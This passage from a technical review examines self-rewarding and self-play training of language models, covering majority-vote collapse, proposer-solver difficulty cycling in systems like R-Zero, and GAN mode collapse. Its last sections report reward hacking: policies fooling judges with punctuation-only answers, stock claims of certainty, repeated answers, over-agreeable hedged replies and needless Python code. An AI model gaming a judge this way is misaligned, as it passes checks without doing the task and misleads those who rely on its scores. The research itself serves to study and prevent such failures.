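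Whether and how soon training collapses depends heavily on the starting model. In He and colleagues' comparison, Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards left by step 200. A related Qwen model that had already learnt from worked solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. The differences are regular enough that He and colleagues use the time to collapse to estimate how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

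### Why accuracy falls instead of levelling off

Sharpening alone would raise the accuracy of a single answer to that of a majority vote, not cause the collapses it is often used to explain. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, is right half the time on average, and has the right majority answer on 60 of them. If no majority answer ever changed, training would raise the accuracy of a single answer from 50% to 60% and leave it there. *SeRL* (2025), a self-training system for models with little data, uses majority-vote rewards to make one response perform as well as a vote among many.

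Sharpening can lower accuracy if the most common answer is wrong often enough. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time on every problem and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, sharpening would take its accuracy from 30% to zero. Accuracy could also rise and then fall if the most common answers tended to have larger leads when they were right, and so won sooner. Sharpening always ends with accuracy equal to the share of problems on which the most common answer was right at the start. If that share was large and a run finishes near zero, the most common answer must have changed from right to wrong on some problems.

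Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed such a loss in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, where they trained three Qwen3 models on maths problems and checked the majority labels against the true answers during training. Label accuracy fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. In a further run, they used the true answers to find the wrong labels and left those problems out of the update. Training then stayed stable, which is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same pattern in three other Qwen models, where the vote's accuracy declined sharply under majority-vote training.

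The theorem doesn't predict this collapse because it assumes each problem has a separate distribution over answers. A real model uses one set of weights for all problems, so an update on one problem changes its answers to others. Under the majority-vote objective, a model earns a reward of 1 on every rollout whether it gives each problem its original majority answer or answers 1 to every problem. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish the two behaviors, and always answering 1 may be easier for the network to learn.

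Shared weights can also help. Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote training raised the vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, and even the average single answer became more accurate than the original vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that sharpening the answers to each problem separately can't produce this result, so some correct information must have passed from one problem to another.

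Their explanation is that wrong votes largely cancel out. Each update sums the gradients from a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Correct votes tend to push the weights in a common direction, such as towards more careful working, while wrong votes push them in different directions. In one batch, Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority on 76 problems, but the full update still favoured the right answer on 82% of them.

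Wilson and colleagues checked this by computing two updates from the same responses, one using rewards from the vote and the other using rewards from the true answers. They measured the cosine between the updates, which is 1 when the updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After correcting for sampling noise, they found a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, for all five models they examined.

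They also deliberately corrupted the true labels. Reversing a random 20% of the rewards left the direction of the update intact. Reversing 20% by length instead, so that the longest correct responses counted as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, cut the cosine to 0.29. Reversing 31% this way lowered it to −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from the right direction. So the number of errors matters less than whether they push the update in the same direction.

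This account fits the early gains and suggests how they end. Giving every problem the same answer is an extreme case of a shared error. As this habit spreads, the wrong votes reinforce one another instead of cancelling out. The account would also explain the masking result of Wang, Lu and colleagues, because leaving out wrong labels removes nearly all the reward for giving the same answer every time.

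No experiment has yet tracked the gradients through that change. Wilson and colleagues analysed training only up to step 20, when the errors still cancelled within each batch. One early sign of trouble was that the gap between the vote reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while it stayed near 0.09 in a parallel run with true labels. Another was that the errors built up slightly faster than independent errors would over the nine steps they compared.

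After step 15, the entropy of the model's text rose sharply, whereas simple sharpening would lower it. Because the vote counts only final answers, the reasoning can become more random while the answers become more alike, as in the collapsed Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Some of the early gains may come from the training process rather than from information in the votes. Wilson and colleagues used one Qwen model for all their training runs, and they acknowledge that Qwen models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

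### Why a small set of problems is safer

Collapse depends on the number of training problems, as expected if one shared habit causes it. He et al. trained on subsets of DAPO ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The results at 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

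With 32 problems, the model trains on each one 600 times. Its answers to each problem soon all agree, so every rollout earns the same reward and the advantages fall to zero. Training then nearly stops, before a general habit has formed. With 16,384 problems, the model trains on each about once, so it can raise its reward only by learning something that makes its answers agree on new problems. But repetition isn't enough to prevent collapse, because the runs with 512 problems repeated each one about 37 times and still collapsed.

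He et al. offer the related explanation that training on a small set of problems changes the model locally and leaves its general behaviour alone. They report a KL divergence from the original model of 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because they measured the divergence on the training problems and not on new ones.

Another test used 32 problems, chosen so that the model's majority answer was wrong on almost all of them and more than 40% of 64 rollouts agreed on it. After 100 training steps, the model had converged on wrong answers to all 32 problems, but its accuracy on two sets of competition problems had still improved.

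This result complicates the advice from Wilson and colleagues, who recommend fresh, varied problems because they expect errors to accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same ones. Errors did accumulate on the 32 problems, but the damage was limited to those problems. Fresh problems help wrong votes cancel at first, but the general collapse occurs on the large datasets that supply them.

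He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one per run, using the average log-probability of an answer as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

They then trained separately on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. Each time, the model learnt to solve two other problems without training on them. However, those two were favourable cases, because the model had also learnt to solve them when trained on them directly in the earlier experiment. The result shows that a model can get worse at one problem while improving on another, but not how often this happens.

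Training can ruin a model even when the majority vote is fixed. In an extreme test, He and colleagues took one set of rollouts for 1,024 problems, fixed the majority labels, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The proxy reward reached 1, and accuracy on all three sets of competition problems fell to zero. Since the labels could not drift, the damage must have come from pushing the weights so far on stale samples. Fixed labels can help in ordinary training, which keeps drawing new rollouts. With majority labels from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fresh rollouts at each step, training on DAPO remains stable and reaches about the same accuracy as the moving vote's peak.

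### What the guarantees leave open

Some theoretical work reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. Fu and colleagues, whose theorem shows that a self-rewarding loop recovers from a poor start, present repetition as a safeguard against collapse. They first prove that a single round can fail. In the worst case, the chance that the model still gives its own favourite response a probability of no more than 1/2 is at least of the order of

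$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors in $n$ and $\kappa_0$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training could choose from. The quantity $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's average inverse probability for its favourite response. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 responses has a $\kappa_0$ of 1,000, so one round with about 1,000 samples is unreliable.

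The recovery over later rounds doesn't contradict the experiments, because the model regains confidence, not accuracy. A model that writes the same sentence in reply to every prompt would be a complete success by the theorem's standard, since its average inverse probability is 1, the lowest possible value. The final guarantee also concerns the final model's most probable response, which may differ from the starting model's.

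The proof also assumes that the model's confidence in its favourite response, and that response's lead over the next one, stay above some positive minimum in every round. The set of available models must also contain the exact solution to each round's objective. In practice, an update takes a limited number of steps with shared weights, and fitting one problem can change the answers to another. The theorem does not account for one answer spreading systematically across problems.

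*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), by Audrey Huang and colleagues, gives an earlier account of sharpening that is easier to reconcile with collapse. In this account, a model can often recognise a good response that it seldom writes. Training shifts probability towards the responses the model rates highly, so that a single sample can replace a compute-heavy search through many. As Fu and colleagues note, this analysis doesn't cover repeated rounds. It can explain an early gain where the model's ratings track quality, but it doesn't predict what happens by the thousandth step.

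The positive results and the collapses are therefore compatible. Sharpening improves accuracy as long as the model's most common answers are right more often than its average answers. A theorem about confidence doesn't establish that condition, and it can stop holding during long training. A judge that uses different evidence may stay reliable for longer. When He and colleagues had a model check its own answers to arithmetic puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, the reward's accuracy dropped early but then partly recovered.

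### The answers that disappear

Losses from sharpening may not show up in average accuracy. A common measure of these losses is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If the model solves a problem with probability $q$ per sample, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-q)^k$.

In the example with three answers, suppose the correct one starts with a share of 0.35, so 64 samples would almost certainly include it. After three idealised steps its share is 0.04, but pass@64 is still about 93%. After six steps pass@64 is about 13%. A model can thus become very unlikely to answer correctly in a single attempt while a large sample still usually includes the right answer, and a few more steps can make that answer hard to find even in a large sample. Once a correct minority answer stops turning up, it can't earn a reward, so training can't bring it back. A bonus for novelty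 would counteract this, but it would also reward unusual wrong answers.

In short runs, answers become more concentrated without a clear loss of coverage. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single answer by 24 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers by less than 3. With true labels, the gains were 26 and 10 points. The vote-trained model therefore mostly learned to give its consensus answer at the first attempt. On the hardest problems, pass@64 after 10 steps was 86.2% with votes and 85.5% with true labels, so training on votes had not yet reduced variety more than training on true labels had.

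A model can also lose variety when its rewards don't depend on its own judgement. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied Absolute Zero, in which one model sets and solves coding problems and a program checks the answers. They compared two trained models with the original Qwen2.5-Coder models on coding and competition maths. The trained models did better when $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small. The original models did better when $k$ was large, although that difference was not statistically significant. Entropy also fell during training.

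Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, whatever the source of the reward. A self-judged reward adds the risk that the answers converge on a mistake, and it may make them converge faster. In He and colleagues' comparison, entropy fell faster with majority-vote rewards than with rewards based on true labels.

Training a model to write its own problems can also speed up the collapse. In the smaller of the two models that Chae and colleagues trained, entropy stayed higher when they froze the proposer and updated only the solver. They suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the weights. Entropy was also consistently higher when the model proposed problems than when it solved them, so the answers lost more variety than the questions.

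## Cycling when a model sets its own problems

A GAN generator that has collapsed onto one kind of output often moves on to another. Researchers usually demonstrate this with points on a plane. The real points form eight tight clusters spaced evenly around a circle, and each cluster is a mode, or kind of output, that the generator should cover. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained a standard GAN on such data. At any one time, its generator put nearly all its points on a single cluster. It moved from cluster to cluster and never covered them all at once.

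The formula for the best possible discriminator explains the movement. Suppose every generated point sits on the top cluster, which holds an eighth of the real data. The best discriminator gives that cluster a score of 0.125/(0.125 + 1), or about 0.11. It gives the other seven clusters a score of 1 because they have no generated points. The generator therefore moves to one of them, say the next one clockwise. The discriminator then lowers its score for that cluster, and the generator moves on. By then the top cluster scores 1 again, because no generated points are left there, and the generator can return to it.

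Metz and colleagues compared this chase to rock-paper-scissors and noted that it can go on forever or die out, depending on how fast the two networks change. The Dirac-GAN's circling is a simpler version with one point and one slope. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) replaced the generator network with freely moving points, which still switched between clusters together. The switching therefore doesn't require a neural network generator.

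Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, blamed the return to old clusters on catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose old skills while learning new ones. A discriminator normally trains only on the generator's current samples, so it stops recognising earlier ones as fake. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found that this forgetting happens even when the real data never change, and that it can keep training from converging. Liang and colleagues added a penalty on changing the weights that had mattered for recognising earlier samples, which improved both image and text generation. Even without forgetting, though, the best possible discriminator would raise its score for a cluster that the generator had left, because its scores depend on the generator's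 current output and not on its past output.

### How R-Zero sets and solves problems

When a model trains by majority vote on a fixed set of problems, nothing pushes it away from an answer it has settled on. A proposer-solver game pushes the proposer toward new problems, but it doesn't push the solver away from its answers. The proposer is rewarded for problems that the solver can't yet answer reliably, and it loses that reward as the solver trains on them.

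R-Zero is the system in which researchers have studied this most closely. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model and train them separately, one as proposer and one as solver. A round begins with the proposer. It writes maths problems, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed for now, answers each problem ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the problem earns

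$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A problem earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree, and 0 if all ten agree. Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with earlier results on learning efficiency, which show that the variance of a right-or-wrong reward sets a lower bound on how far the solver is from the best policy. That variance, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, is greatest at one half.

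The proposer's reward also includes a repetition penalty like J-Zero's. A program groups problems that share many word sequences, then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every problem in that group. The reward is 0 if the result would be negative or the problem is badly formatted.

After five updates, the proposer writes 8,000 new problems. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the program keeps the problems on which between three and seven answers agree. The most common answer to each problem becomes its label for a majority-vote reward. The solver trains on these problems for 15 updates, and the next round begins.

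*Learning What to Practice* (2026) adopts both parts of the proposer's reward, the peak at one half and the penalty within each batch.

The reward depends on whether the solver's answers agree, not on their accuracy, so a problem on which half the answers make the same mistake gets the same reward as one the solver gets right half the time. As the problems get harder, more of the labels are wrong. Huang and colleagues found that label accuracy, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

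This loop could cycle if the proposer is rewarded for returning to a kind of problem it has abandoned. Suppose the proposer writes mostly geometry problems. The solver trains on them, its answers start to agree, and the reward for geometry falls, so the proposer switches to counting problems. The repetition penalty covers only the current batch, so it doesn't discourage a later return to geometry, but geometry must also become worth proposing again. In a GAN, a neglected cluster's score recovers automatically. In R-Zero, an old kind of problem regains its reward only if the solver's answers to it become less consistent, for instance because the solver forgets. The proposer could also return to geometry if the solver never mastered it, because geometry would then have kept some reward throughout.

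### A step in the wrong direction

The proposer's target moves whenever the solver learns. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, argue that this alone makes such training unstable, and they prove a theorem about it in a model with two numbers. The solver has an ability $\phi$ and each problem has a difficulty $\tau$. The solver succeeds with probability

$$\sigma(\phi - \tau) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\phi-\tau)}}$$

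and the proposer's objective is highest when this probability is one half, which happens when difficulty equals ability.

Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the proposer's problems have difficulty 0.4. The solver succeeds 40% of the time, slightly below the target, so the proposer lowers the difficulty to 0.3. The solver then trains, and its ability rises to 1. It now succeeds 67% of the time, which is above the target. If the proposer had left the difficulty at 0.4, the success rate would have been 65%, which is closer to the target but still too high, so the proposer should have made the problems harder.

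Under the theorem, this happens whenever the difficulty lies between the solver's old and new abilities, provided the proposer's step is small. Outside that range, the update still helps. At difficulty 1.5, the solver succeeds 18% of the time before training and 38% after, so easier problems are the right choice in both cases.

This proves that updates can be stale, but not that difficulty oscillates forever. Suppose the example continues, with the solver gaining 1 each round and the proposer moving by 0.1. The second round starts with ability 1 and difficulty 0.3, so the problems are too easy and the proposer makes them harder. In the third round, ability is 2 and difficulty is 0.4, so the problems are still too easy. From then on, every update points in the right direction, and the only problem is that difficulty falls further behind ability. The reversals would repeat only if the proposer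 kept overshooting the solver's ability, which the small steps in the theorem rule out as long as the solver keeps improving.

The problem also gets smaller as the solver's updates get smaller. If the solver gained only 0.1 per round, the proposer would take a wrong step only when the difficulty exceeded the solver's ability by 0.1 or less. The Dirac-GAN, by contrast, circles even when its updates are infinitely small.

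### Harder, easier, harder

An uneven reward curve doesn't show that a real system is cycling. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver's reward drops sharply every ten steps only because that is when it receives a new batch of harder problems.

In a better test, Fan and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves, saved the proposer and solver from each round, and measured how accurately every solver answered every proposer's problems. They treated answers from the model DeepSeek-3.2 as correct. In a stable loop, later problems should be harder for any given solver, and later solvers should do better on any given set of problems. Neither pattern held consistently. The third proposer's problems were harder than the earlier ones, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again.

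They also point out that accuracy on the diagonal of their table, where proposers and solvers are matched by round, averaged about 0.44 and showed no trend towards 0.5. This is weaker evidence of instability, because R-Zero aims for 50% agreement with the majority answer. Some majority answers are wrong, so accuracy would fall below 50% even if the proposer hit its target exactly.

A single rise, fall and rise over five rounds is a reversal consistent with the theorem, but it is too short to establish a cycle. It also does not show that the fourth proposer returned to earlier problems, since new problems can also be easy.

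Other measurements show difficulty rising more steadily. Huang and colleagues tested the solver from the first round on problems from three successive rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 53% to 47%. The untrained base model scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the same sets. The 4.5-point rise on the second set could easily be chance rather than a dip in difficulty, because each set had only 200 problems.

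*DARC* avoids the moving target by training the two roles one after the other. The proposer receives a document and a target success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and writes a problem based on the document. A fixed solver attempts the problem eight times, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the distance between the measured rate and the target. For example, three successes with a target of 50% give a reward of 0.875. A problem that isn't based on the document gets a reward of −1. Fan and colleagues then freeze the proposer, collect its problems, and train the solver on them from easy to hard. The same model produces the labels by majority vote with the document in view, while the solver answers without it.

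Because the fixed solver never improves, the proposer's updates can't become outdated. The solver being trained improved steadily on held-out maths problems. Averaged over nine tests, *DARC*'s 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.3 and R-Zero scored 53.7. R-Zero uses no documents, so SPICE, which trains the two roles together, is a fairer comparison. Fan and colleagues ran SPICE on the same documents as *DARC*, and it scored 53.9. With a smaller model, *DARC* scored 52.2 and SPICE scored 50.2. The gap of about two points can't be credited to separate training alone, since *DARC* also orders its problems by difficulty and produces labels differently.

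### Old problems in new rounds

Problems can cycle in content as well as in difficulty. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained R-Zero over several rounds and found that new problems increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds, even though the repetition penalty fell, which suggested that the problems were becoming more varied. To check this, they had GPT-4o compare each new problem with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged to be duplicates in meaning rose from 71% to 84%.

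The penalty misses this repetition for two reasons. It compares problems only within a batch, so it doesn't penalize a copy of a problem from the previous round. It also compares wording, so it can miss problems that are worded differently but require the same math. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits requires the same pair of equations as one about vehicles and wheels.

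*R-Diverse* keeps R-Zero's loop but changes how it measures repetition. A code-writing model turns each problem into a short Python program that solves it, with generic variables in place of the chickens or cars. A second network converts each program into a vector, so that similar procedures get similar vectors. The cosine between two vectors measures how much the two problems rely on the same skill.

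A memory bank stores the vectors of problems from all earlier rounds that passed the difficulty filter. A new problem pays a penalty of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[s_{\max}-0.5]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s_{\text{mean}}-0.25]_+$$

where $s_{\max}$ is its similarity to the closest stored problem, $s_{\text{mean}}$ is its average similarity to the whole bank, and $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into 0. A problem with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25. The average matters because a problem can differ from every stored one and still fall in a region that the proposer has already covered thoroughly. Old problems also make up 30% of the solver's training set, a form of replay meant to prevent forgetting.

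Li and colleagues ran both systems for five rounds. The table gives average scores on seven sets of maths problems.

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero, best round | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

Under R-Zero, the smaller model lost almost all of its gains, while *R-Diverse* improved in every round. Removing the memory bank from *R-Diverse*, including replay, lowered the smaller model's score the most, from 52.6 to 49.6. Going back to comparing words instead of skills lowered it to 50.5, and removing only replay lowered it to 51.2.

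The proposer also evidently kept matching its problems to the solver's level despite being pushed towards new ones. The solver that each new proposer trained against got between 47% and 50.5% of that proposer's problems right, and the problems generally became harder for the base model.

Li and colleagues describe R-Zero's repetition as cycling between modes, but their measurements fit ordinary mode collapse equally well. A proposer that wrote the same few kinds of problem in every round would also produce many duplicates of earlier problems. Showing cycling would require seeing a kind of problem disappear and later return. The proposer's entropy also stayed low throughout R-Zero's training, as expected if it kept writing similar problems. Part of the rise in duplicates may come from the measurement, because the stock of earlier problems grows each round and a close match becomes easier to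 find. That can't be the main effect, though, since the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53% under *R-Diverse*.

### One model in both roles

R-Zero's proposer and solver have separate weights, so the proposer is more like a GAN's opponent than a self-judging model is. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which one model writes and solves the problems. The table compares the two versions, both starting from a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 42.6 before training.

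| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths score, separate models | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Maths score, shared model | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| Correct labels (%), separate models | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |
| Correct labels (%), shared model | 63.4 | 46.6 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

The shared model did best after the first round and got worse from then on. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. In the adversarial systems described earlier, however, one shared model did about as well as two. Those systems trained on real examples, and R-Zero has none, which suggests that sharing weights does more harm when nothing outside the loop corrects the labels.

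Wrong labels don't explain the whole decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters started to get worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. The score did not recover in either version of R-Zero after it began to fall, so these runs show decay rather than cycling.

Sharing weights doesn't always lead to early decline. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a program checks the shared model's answers. Chae and colleagues sampled 800 of its problems from different stages of training and found that the later ones were harder. They report no cycling. When they replaced the proposer reward with one that peaks at a 50% success rate, as R-Zero's does, final accuracy fell by 2%, so aiming for that rate doesn't guarantee better training, even with reliable answers.

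*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both proposer and solver, on general instructions instead of maths. Each update combines the losses from the two roles. Kuba and colleagues cite the instability of adversarial training as a reason not to use a separate model for each role. In their basic version, a separate reward model scores the solver's answers, and the proposer's reward is the negative of the average score, which makes the game zero-sum.

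The zero-sum game sometimes degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learnt to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code helped, because the reward model scored such answers highly. This happened despite the KL penalty, which was partly meant to stop the proposer from writing meaningless text.

The remedy was a second reward that the model gives itself. A frozen copy of the original model reads each instruction and answer and awards up to seven points, for example for a clear instruction and a helpful reply. These points are added to the solver's reward, and their average for each instruction is added to the proposer's. Suppose the solver averages 1 from the reward model on each of two instructions. In the zero-sum game, the proposer would earn −1 for both. If the frozen copy gives an average of 6 points on the first and 2 on the second, the proposer instead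 earns 5 and 1. Both roles now earn more when the exchange is sensible, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, but the benefit to answer quality was modest. They compared trained models with the original Llama model, using GPT-4o as the judge. A model trained by reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9% of the comparisons. Further self-play with the quality reward raised this to 43.1%, while the zero-sum version lowered it to 40.0%. When self-play started from the original model instead, the two versions were almost level, at 40.6% and 40.1%.

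The quality reward keeps the proposer's instructions from degenerating into nonsense, which is a different failure from cycling. The proposer's published examples move in one direction, from a question about Montessori classrooms after 500 updates to a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters after 1,500. The frozen judge may also narrow the range of instructions. Results got worse on a set of typical chatbot requests, and Kuba and colleagues suspect that training favoured tidy, structured prompts.

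### Loops without opposed roles

There is little reason to expect cycling when a model only answers given problems and rewards its own answers. In the toy model of three judges, the output cycled only with the opponent as judge. An answer could lose its lead and later regain it only if something else weakened it, such as interference from training on other problems.

There is little evidence about cycling. He et al. found that the leading answer kept its lead, but they tracked this on only four problems. In a few of their other runs the leading answer changed, but they don't report it changing back. Most studies publish average reward and accuracy, which can stay level while individual answers appear and disappear. Chance can also flip the label between two nearly tied answers from one step to the next, which could be mistaken for cycling.

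The clearest example of cycling in a language model comes from RARO, an adversarial training loop in which the policy rotated through a fixed set of tricks for fooling the judge. R-Zero shows reversals in difficulty and heavy repetition of old problems, but nobody has yet shown its proposer dropping a type of problem and later returning to it.

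## Answers that win the judge's approval without being better

RARO's policy cycled through its tricks because the judge kept learning to detect them. If the judge doesn't learn, a policy can keep producing the same kind of answer once it finds one that scores well without being better.

GANs are open to the same exploitation, though usually not for long. A discriminator learns from a limited number of samples and makes mistakes, and the generator's gradient leads towards those mistakes as readily as towards realism. Suppose 2% of real photographs contain fine stripes and the generated pictures so far contain none. The discriminator learns to treat stripes as a sign of a real photograph, so the generator adds them to every picture. In the discriminator's next batch, about 2 of 100 real pictures and all 100 generated ones have stripes. Based on stripes alone, the probability that a striped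 picture is real is now 2/(2 + 100), or about 0.02, so the discriminator can learn to treat stripes as a sign of a generated picture.

This correction is incomplete because a single update changes the discriminator only slightly, a small network may be unable to represent the difference between real and generated pictures, and fixing one weakness can create another. But no one has to notice a weakness before training can start to correct it, since every batch contains the generator's latest pictures, labelled as generated, alongside real ones.

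Self-judging loops have no such step, so a flaw in the judge can persist for a whole run. Developers can add one by retraining the judge on the policy's latest output together with evidence from outside the loop. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, did something close to this for models that pick the better of two answers and write a critique. Rewarding only the choice is risky because a model can guess correctly. Even when leading models chose correctly, roughly 20% to 30% of their critiques were flawed. The team therefore rewarded critiques that agreed with human ones, and trained a second network to predict that reward where no human critique existed. They kept retraining this network, like a discriminator, on the model's newest critiques, with human critiques for comparison. Training with this network worked about as well as having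 a human critique for every example.

### Which flaw gets exploited first

A flaw in the judge does no harm until the policy produces an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict how a training run would go wrong. They trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO, and the only reward was the verdict of a frozen judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges can accept answers with no content. One of them, trained specifically to verify answers, accepted a single punctuation mark as correct on 63% of problems.

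One way to predict which pattern will take hold first is to multiply how often the policy produces each pattern by how often the judge accepts it. In a run with 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The first should therefore take hold sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

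Across 36 runs with seven judges, some pattern took hold in 12, and the first pattern to take hold always had the highest product. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the model on them first, because the original model produced one in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. So the experiment explains which pattern takes hold first, but doesn't estimate how often a model would come across such patterns on its own.

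Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. This follows from how GRPO compares rollouts, which gives a trick the largest advantage where honest attempts usually fail. A trick that earns the only reward among eight rollouts has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with about 0.77 if four of the other rollouts are also rewarded.

Training can move a policy from the trick that was easiest to find to one that the judge accepts more often. Suppose the judge accepts one trick 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. Once nearly every rollout uses the first, the average reward in a group is about 0.6, so the second earns more than average and can take over if the policy still produces it. Lyu and colleagues saw this happen in several runs.

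The researchers also tried repairing the judge by hand, blocking the pattern that had won before in two repeat runs. A different pattern took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. A discriminator's repairs are no more thorough, but it makes a new one at every update.

### A model that marks its own work

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had Qwen3-4B-Base solve the school maths problems in GSM8K and judge each solution with its current weights. They gave the judge the problem, the solution and its final answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". At first, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to more than 90%, close to that of an otherwise identical run that used the true answers.

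Rentschler and Roberts then repeated the experiment and kept training far beyond that point. The reward continued to rise while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic and disconnected from the problems. Some contained emphatic claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion, and others repeated the final answer many times. They attribute this to acquiescence bias, a term from survey research for a tendency to answer yes.

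The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights between the model and its judge. In shorter runs, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge worked about as well as using the current model, but Rentschler and Roberts don't report how the frozen copy fared in a long run. With frozen judges from two other model families, accuracy fell even in the shorter runs. Averaging the verdicts of four models did not prevent the late collapse.

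Rentschler and Roberts added the true answer to the judging prompt for some of the training problems. When they did this for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run, and with 1% it fell only slightly. The model could not tell from the solving prompt which problems the judge could check.

They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose a correct solution gets a "Yes" probability of 0.9 when the judge has no answer key, and a wrong solution with a stock phrase gets 0.99. The trick gains 0.095 in reward. If the judge has the key, it might give the correct solution a probability near 1 and the wrong one 0.001, so the trick loses about 6.9. With keys for 1% of problems, the average gain of 0.094 and the average loss of 0.069 nearly cancel.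 With keys for 10%, the loss is eight times the gain. If the reward were the probability itself, the loss on a checked problem could never exceed 1, and keys for 1% of problems would offset little of the trick's gain. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested this explanation.

Having the true answers doesn't stop a model from neglecting parts of a task that the reward leaves out. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the solving prompt during training, then replaced it with a random answer at test time. Models trained for correctness learnt to justify whatever answer the prompt contained, whether the reward came from a key or from the model's own verdict. When the judging prompt asked instead whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, the trained model got more than 80% of the test problems right.

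A judge can also fail when it can see the correct answer. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. The same model acted as judge. It compared each prediction with the line a person had actually written and scored it for similar meaning and complete information, out of a total of 2. The average reward rose to about 1.4, or 1.8 if the model reasoned before replying.

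Meanwhile, the model became worse at the task. The average log-probability it gave to the real lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. Human annotators, who did not know which line was real, preferred the original model's line 36.5% of the time and never preferred a line from either trained model. The trained models' replies were long and overly agreeable, and some hedged by including several possible replies at once. When Gandhi and colleagues blocked the simpler tricks, others appeared.

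The result probably differs from the maths experiment because the judge had to decide whether a reply meant the same thing as the true answer, which leaves much more room for error than comparing two numbers. A long reply that covers every possibility can also seem complete.

### Separate judges with a stronger referee

A model can also exploit a judge that is separate from it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests that have no answer key. As a stand-in for the truth, they used scores from 0 to 9 given by a large model, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to give the same scores. Some judges scored an answer immediately, while others, with up to 8 billion parameters, wrote out their reasoning first.

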